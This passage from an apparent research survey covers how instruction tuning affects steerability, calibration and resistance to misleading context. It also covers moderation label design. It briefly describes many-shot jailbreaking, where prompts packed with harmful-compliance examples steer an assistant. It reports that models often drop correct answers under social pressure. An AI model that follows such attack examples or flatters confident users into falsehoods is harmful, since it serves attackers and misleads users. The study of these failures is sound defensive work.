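| Gemma-3-12B | 42.0% / 42.7% / 43.0% | 1.53 / 5.08 / 1.40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.4% / 44.1% / 46.7% | 1.56 / 4.41 / 1.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.5% / 41.1% / 40.8% | 1.64 / 1.69 / 1.31 |

On these tasks, the instruct models chose the right answer about as often as the base models. The instruct model was less accurate in nine of the 15 comparisons, including all three on the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, where it scored 0.5 to 2.2 points lower. The gains were mostly on a number-guessing game and on chatbot preferences.

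The large difference is in the loss of Gemma and Qwen, and it comes mainly from confidence in wrong answers. In the number game, a model that always gave each of the two possible answers a 50% probability would have a loss of 0.69. Gemma's instruct version had a loss of 1.80, even though it was right 66% of the time.

The damage depends on how an operator uses the model. If the product shows only the most likely answer, it may lose a point or two of accuracy on tasks like these. If the product uses the model's probabilities, for instance to send uncertain cases to a person, the instruct versions of Gemma and Qwen are much less suitable than their base models. Llama's instruct version is nearly as good as its base model by either measure.

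Confidence also matters when an operator wants a range of views. Sorensen and colleagues described a country to each model and compared the model's probabilities with how people there had answered a survey question. They measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Tuning raised the divergence from 0.09 to 0.27 in both Gemma and Qwen, and from 0.11 to 0.16 in Llama. If someone sampled a thousand simulated respondents from a tuned model, its most probable answer would tend to appear too often, leaving too few minority opinions.

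The researchers suggest three possible causes for the loss of steerability: very strong priors, too much training on tasks with a single right answer, and overfitting to benchmarks. Their experiments don't distinguish between these causes. Each score is an average over different numbers of examples, so it can't show whether an instruct model starts further from the right answer or learns less from each example.

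### How Spectrum Tuning works

Spectrum Tuning starts from the base model and trains it on sequences that resemble the tests. Each sequence begins with a description, for example of a survey and the person who took it, followed by questions and that person's answers in random order. Only the answers count toward the loss. A fifth of the sequences have no description, so the model has to work out the task from the examples.

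At the first answer, the model has only the description of the person. Many answers are possible, and the model minimizes its expected loss by giving each the probability with which it occurs. By the tenth answer, the model also has nine examples of the person's views, and it can lower its loss by shifting its probabilities towards answers that fit those views. Ordinary instruction data usually has one answer per prompt, so it doesn't train this kind of gradual adjustment.

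The researchers trained on about 39,000 sequences and tested on tasks from separate sources. The Spectrum-tuned model had a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy improved in three comparisons, declined in two and tied in ten. The larger decline was in Llama's predictions of flight preferences, where accuracy fell from 42.0% to 33.4%. Training with a smaller batch, and therefore more updates, brought it back to 40.9%.

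One control experiment applied Spectrum tuning to the instruct model instead of the base model. The instruct model's loss on multiple-choice tasks fell from 2.62 times that of the standard Spectrum-tuned model to 1.08 times, and its accuracy rose slightly. An operator who has only an instruct model can therefore repair most of the damage with this training, although the experiment doesn't show whether it restores an old ability or teaches a new one.

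In the other, they trained one model on 3,900 sequences of capability questions and another on 3,900 sequences from Spectrum Suite in the same format. The two had the same multiple-choice loss and differed by one percentage point in relative accuracy. Most of the training's effect on these tests thus seems to have come from practice at predicting a series of answers, whatever the answers were about. The Spectrum Suite data did help with matching the spread of opinions in a population.

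Spectrum Tuning doesn't produce a finished assistant. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, Gemma scored 41% after Spectrum Tuning and 81% in its instruct version. Llama scored 38% and 79%, and Qwen 71% and 87%. Like base models, Spectrum-tuned models generate text to fit any description, including harmful ones. The experiments used short prompts and models of up to 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how a larger assistant would respond to hundreds of examples.

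### How many demonstrations a new behaviour needs

Longer context windows made it practical to put hundreds of demonstrations in a prompt. Agarwal and colleagues tested this approach in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), partly by flipping the sentiment labels on financial news. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* later reused the task and compared it with learning a persona.

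For each persona, such as a psychopathic or a narcissistic one, the researchers asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. The answer that fit the persona was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model couldn't succeed by always agreeing. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took on the personas within 128 demonstrations. It needed substantially more demonstrations to learn the financial task, which had three labels, "Positive", "Neutral" and "Negative", each moved to a different meaning.

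One plausible reason is that a persona leaves "Yes" and "No" with their ordinary meanings, and the demonstrations only need to pick out a type of character that pretraining text already describes. The label task requires the model to apply a mapping that ordinary text rarely contains and that contradicts the meaning of all three words. If this is right, an operator should need fewer examples to convey a viewpoint than to redefine a familiar term.

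In the equation from *Belief Dynamics*, a model with a prior of *p* nats and a coefficient of γ switches to the new behaviour at

*n* = (*p*/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

With γ at 1 and α at 0.5, as before, overcoming a prior of 8 nats requires 64 demonstrations. If activation steering reduces the prior to 6 nats, 36 are enough, so a modest shift in the prior can replace many demonstrations. An explicit instruction might produce a similar shift, but the researchers fitted the equation only to activation steering, not to instructions.

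The researchers found a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and actual switching points for personas, in addition to the 0.96 for flipped labels. But they fitted four parameters for each model and dataset, using averages over 100 prompts at each number of demonstrations. An operator would have to collect similar data before making a prediction, which would hold for the average prompt, not a particular one.

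Model size also changes the estimate, as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct began to match personas after only a few examples. Activation steering requires access to the model's internals, and very strong steering pushed the answers towards chance. The comparison covered only instruct models, so the extra demonstrations that flipped labels required may be unrelated to tuning.

### When resistance protects the user

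An assistant's context may contain a user's mistaken belief, a false web page or an attack, as well as what the operator wrote. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. *Belief Dynamics* describes this attack with the same curve as persona learning, so a change that lets an operator's examples work sooner could do the same for an attacker's.

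Two studies from 2026 tested base and tuned models on false statements. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 facts and phrased a false alternative to each in 19 ways, such as a plain claim that London is the capital of France, a command to remember it, or a report that someone's brother believes it. They asked the model two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one. They kept only facts that the model got right without the statement, and counted it as following the context only if both answers matched the false statement.

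In most pairs, the base model followed the false statements about as often as the instruct version, or more. The clear exception was Qwen3-8B, whose instruct version agreed with the context 18.1% more than the base model did. The general direction matches the results with flipped labels.

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, larger models followed flipped labels more, whereas the larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models that Du and colleagues tested followed false statements less. A general tendency to follow the prompt can't explain both results. Larger models may be better at distinguishing a convention that an author is free to choose from a factual claim that can be wrong. That would help operators, but testing it directly would require giving the same models both kinds of conflict.

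In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) studied how easily models give up a correct answer under social pressure. They asked 56 models, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, to choose between a true answer and a plausible false one, then added pressure towards the false answer, such as an expert's endorsement, a user's stated certainty or an offer of money.

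On average across the models, an expert's endorsement changed the answer in 55% of trials, a very sure user's in 47%, and a very unsure user's in 17%. When the prompt gave the user's profession or age but no endorsement, fewer than 1% of answers changed.

The instruct model was more robust than its base model in 17 of 23 matched pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. An operator using a small instruct model therefore can't assume that tuning has made it harder to mislead.

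De Marez and colleagues also measured where the added robustness came from. They define the truth margin as the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the false one, before any pressure. The answer changes when pressure lowers this margin by more than its starting value. The calculation resembles the one for flipped labels, with the truth margin in place of the label prior and social pressure in place of the demonstrations.

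Tuning raised the median truth margin by 10.75 nats on items that both the tuned model and its untuned counterpart answered correctly without pressure. Pressure also moved the tuned models further, by a median of 2.67 nats, but this was too little to cancel the gain. The share of answers that changed under pressure fell from 23.3% to 16.3%. These figures cover 28,704 paired trials but only 87 questions, and the average benefit across models is uncertain because tuning helps at some model sizes and hurts at others.

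Greater confidence explains part of the rise. The tuned models' margins varied 3.9 times as much as the base models'. After the researchers divided by each model's own spread, the truth margin still rose by 1.10 standard deviations, while the difference in the effect of pressure was indistinguishable from zero. If tuning had only multiplied every number by the same factor, both differences would have disappeared. So the balance shifted towards what the model already knew, whereas it hardly changed in Gao and Gao's label tests on Qwen3-4B.

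This resistance is useful when a user is confidently wrong about a fact, such as where a city is. But operators can define their own terms. If a company decides what "customer" means in its own records, an assistant that corrects the definition is failing at its task. An assistant should ideally accept conventions from people entitled to set them while holding on to facts, but none of these experiments measured both.

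### A moderation label with a house meaning

Content moderation illustrates how the choice of method depends on the kind of conflict. A forum's moderators might use "safe" as shorthand for "safe to delete", which reverses the usual meanings: abusive posts are labelled "safe" and ordinary posts "unsafe". A children's reading site might use "safe" only for posts that a seven-year-old can read alone. A polite discussion of a famine would be "unsafe" there, but most posts would keep their usual label.

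The forum can easily avoid this problem. Its software can ask the model to choose between "delete" and "keep", and the software can then write "safe" or "unsafe" in the database. The words in the prompt then have their usual meanings, so the model has no prior to overcome. This is an inference rather than a tested result for moderation, but models did best with normal labels in almost all the label experiments.

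Neutral codes, such as "K1" and "K2", are the next best choice for the forum when no ordinary word fits. Wei et al. and Kossen et al. both found arbitrary labels easier to learn than flipped ones. But codes remove the information carried by the label words, which Flan-PaLM relied on heavily. For the reading site, where the usual meaning of "safe" is mostly right, codes could do more harm than good.

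A rule takes little effort to write, and the children's site needs one anyway because no short label conveys its standard. The evidence on rules alone is mixed. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct often followed redefinitions, but Mistral-7B-Instruct rarely did without matching demonstrations. Phrasing may also matter. In tests by Du and colleagues, models followed commands, formal statements and appeals to authority more than average, and hedged statements and questions less. A rule that begins "Label a post safe only if" may therefore work better than "we might call these posts safe", although those tests used false facts, not definitions.

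Adding demonstrations helps only if they show where the house meaning differs from the ordinary one. Suppose the two standards disagree on 10% of posts. Eight random posts will include no contested post 43% of the time. Thirty-two will include about three, which a model could reasonably treat as errors. If the prior probability of a special definition is one in a thousand and 20% of labels look wrong, three contested examples raise that probability to only 6%, using the formula from the section on assumed normal use.

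If the site instead chose only contested posts, every example would carry the label "unsafe", and Liu found that models tend to copy a label that never varies. A better set would mix contested posts with ones that are plainly suitable for children, so that both labels appear. This advice follows from the earlier experiments, but nobody appears to have tested it on a narrowed moderation label.

Fine-tuning is the most expensive option, but it has the strongest evidence of producing a true reversal, from the swapped-answer puzzle and symbol tuning. Spectrum Tuning may suit the reading site better because the training tasks in Spectrum Suite include individual raters' judgments of unsafe conversations and hateful comments. An operator would have to check that the tuned model still follows its other instructions.

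| Option | What the evidence supports | What rests on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral codes | Models learn arbitrary labels more easily than flipped ones | Codes suit the forum better than the reading site |
| Explicit rule | Rules can change label use, but results vary by model; agreement with demonstrations helps | Formal, direct wording helps with definitions as it does with false facts |
| More demonstrations | An instruct model learned moved sentiment labels when it had enough of them | Contested posts teach more than random ones, if both labels appear |
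| Fine-tuning | It taught swapped answers on a puzzle, and symbol tuning carried over to new tasks | Similar training would work for a moderation scheme |

Whichever option it chooses, the site should report accuracy on contested posts separately. A model that ignored the house definition but made no other mistakes would score 90% overall and zero on the contested posts. The site should also test the model on posts written to influence their own label, for example with a claim that an expert has approved them. A method that makes the model more responsive to the operator's examples may also make it more responsive to these posts.

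### A separate channel for control

Ordinary models can confuse an operator's rule with a user's text because both arrive in one stream of tokens. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes making them separate inputs from the start of pretraining. Its example is a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit, which has to infer from the context which source it is continuing. Anyone who writes a few Reddit-like sentences can therefore change its style. If the source is a separate input, the model no longer infers it from those sentences.

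Their model, MANCELLE-3B, has 844 control units in place of a single source label. Each unit stands for a group of related text features that the researchers extracted from another language model. During pretraining, a separate encoder receives the units that describe the next stretch of text, and the model learns to use them to predict that text. The part of the network that generates text can use the encoder's output but can't change it. Users of the finished model can describe the behaviour they want in a sentence, and another component translates the sentence into units.

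Castillo and colleagues report that this model withstood adversarial prompts that defeated prompting and activation steering on comparable open models. They describe its steering as competitive with that of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and its robustness as much higher, though it was trained on less than 5% as many tokens. Only a developer who trains a model from scratch can use this method, so it isn't an alternative to the four options for the forum or the reading site.

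A reversed label would also be hard for it. The control units describe the text the model is about to write, such as its topic or tone. The forum needs "safe" after an abusive post and "unsafe" after an ordinary one, but a unit that made "safe" more likely would do so after both kinds of post. The separate channel could protect a rule from the posts it applies to, but the model would still have to learn the rule.
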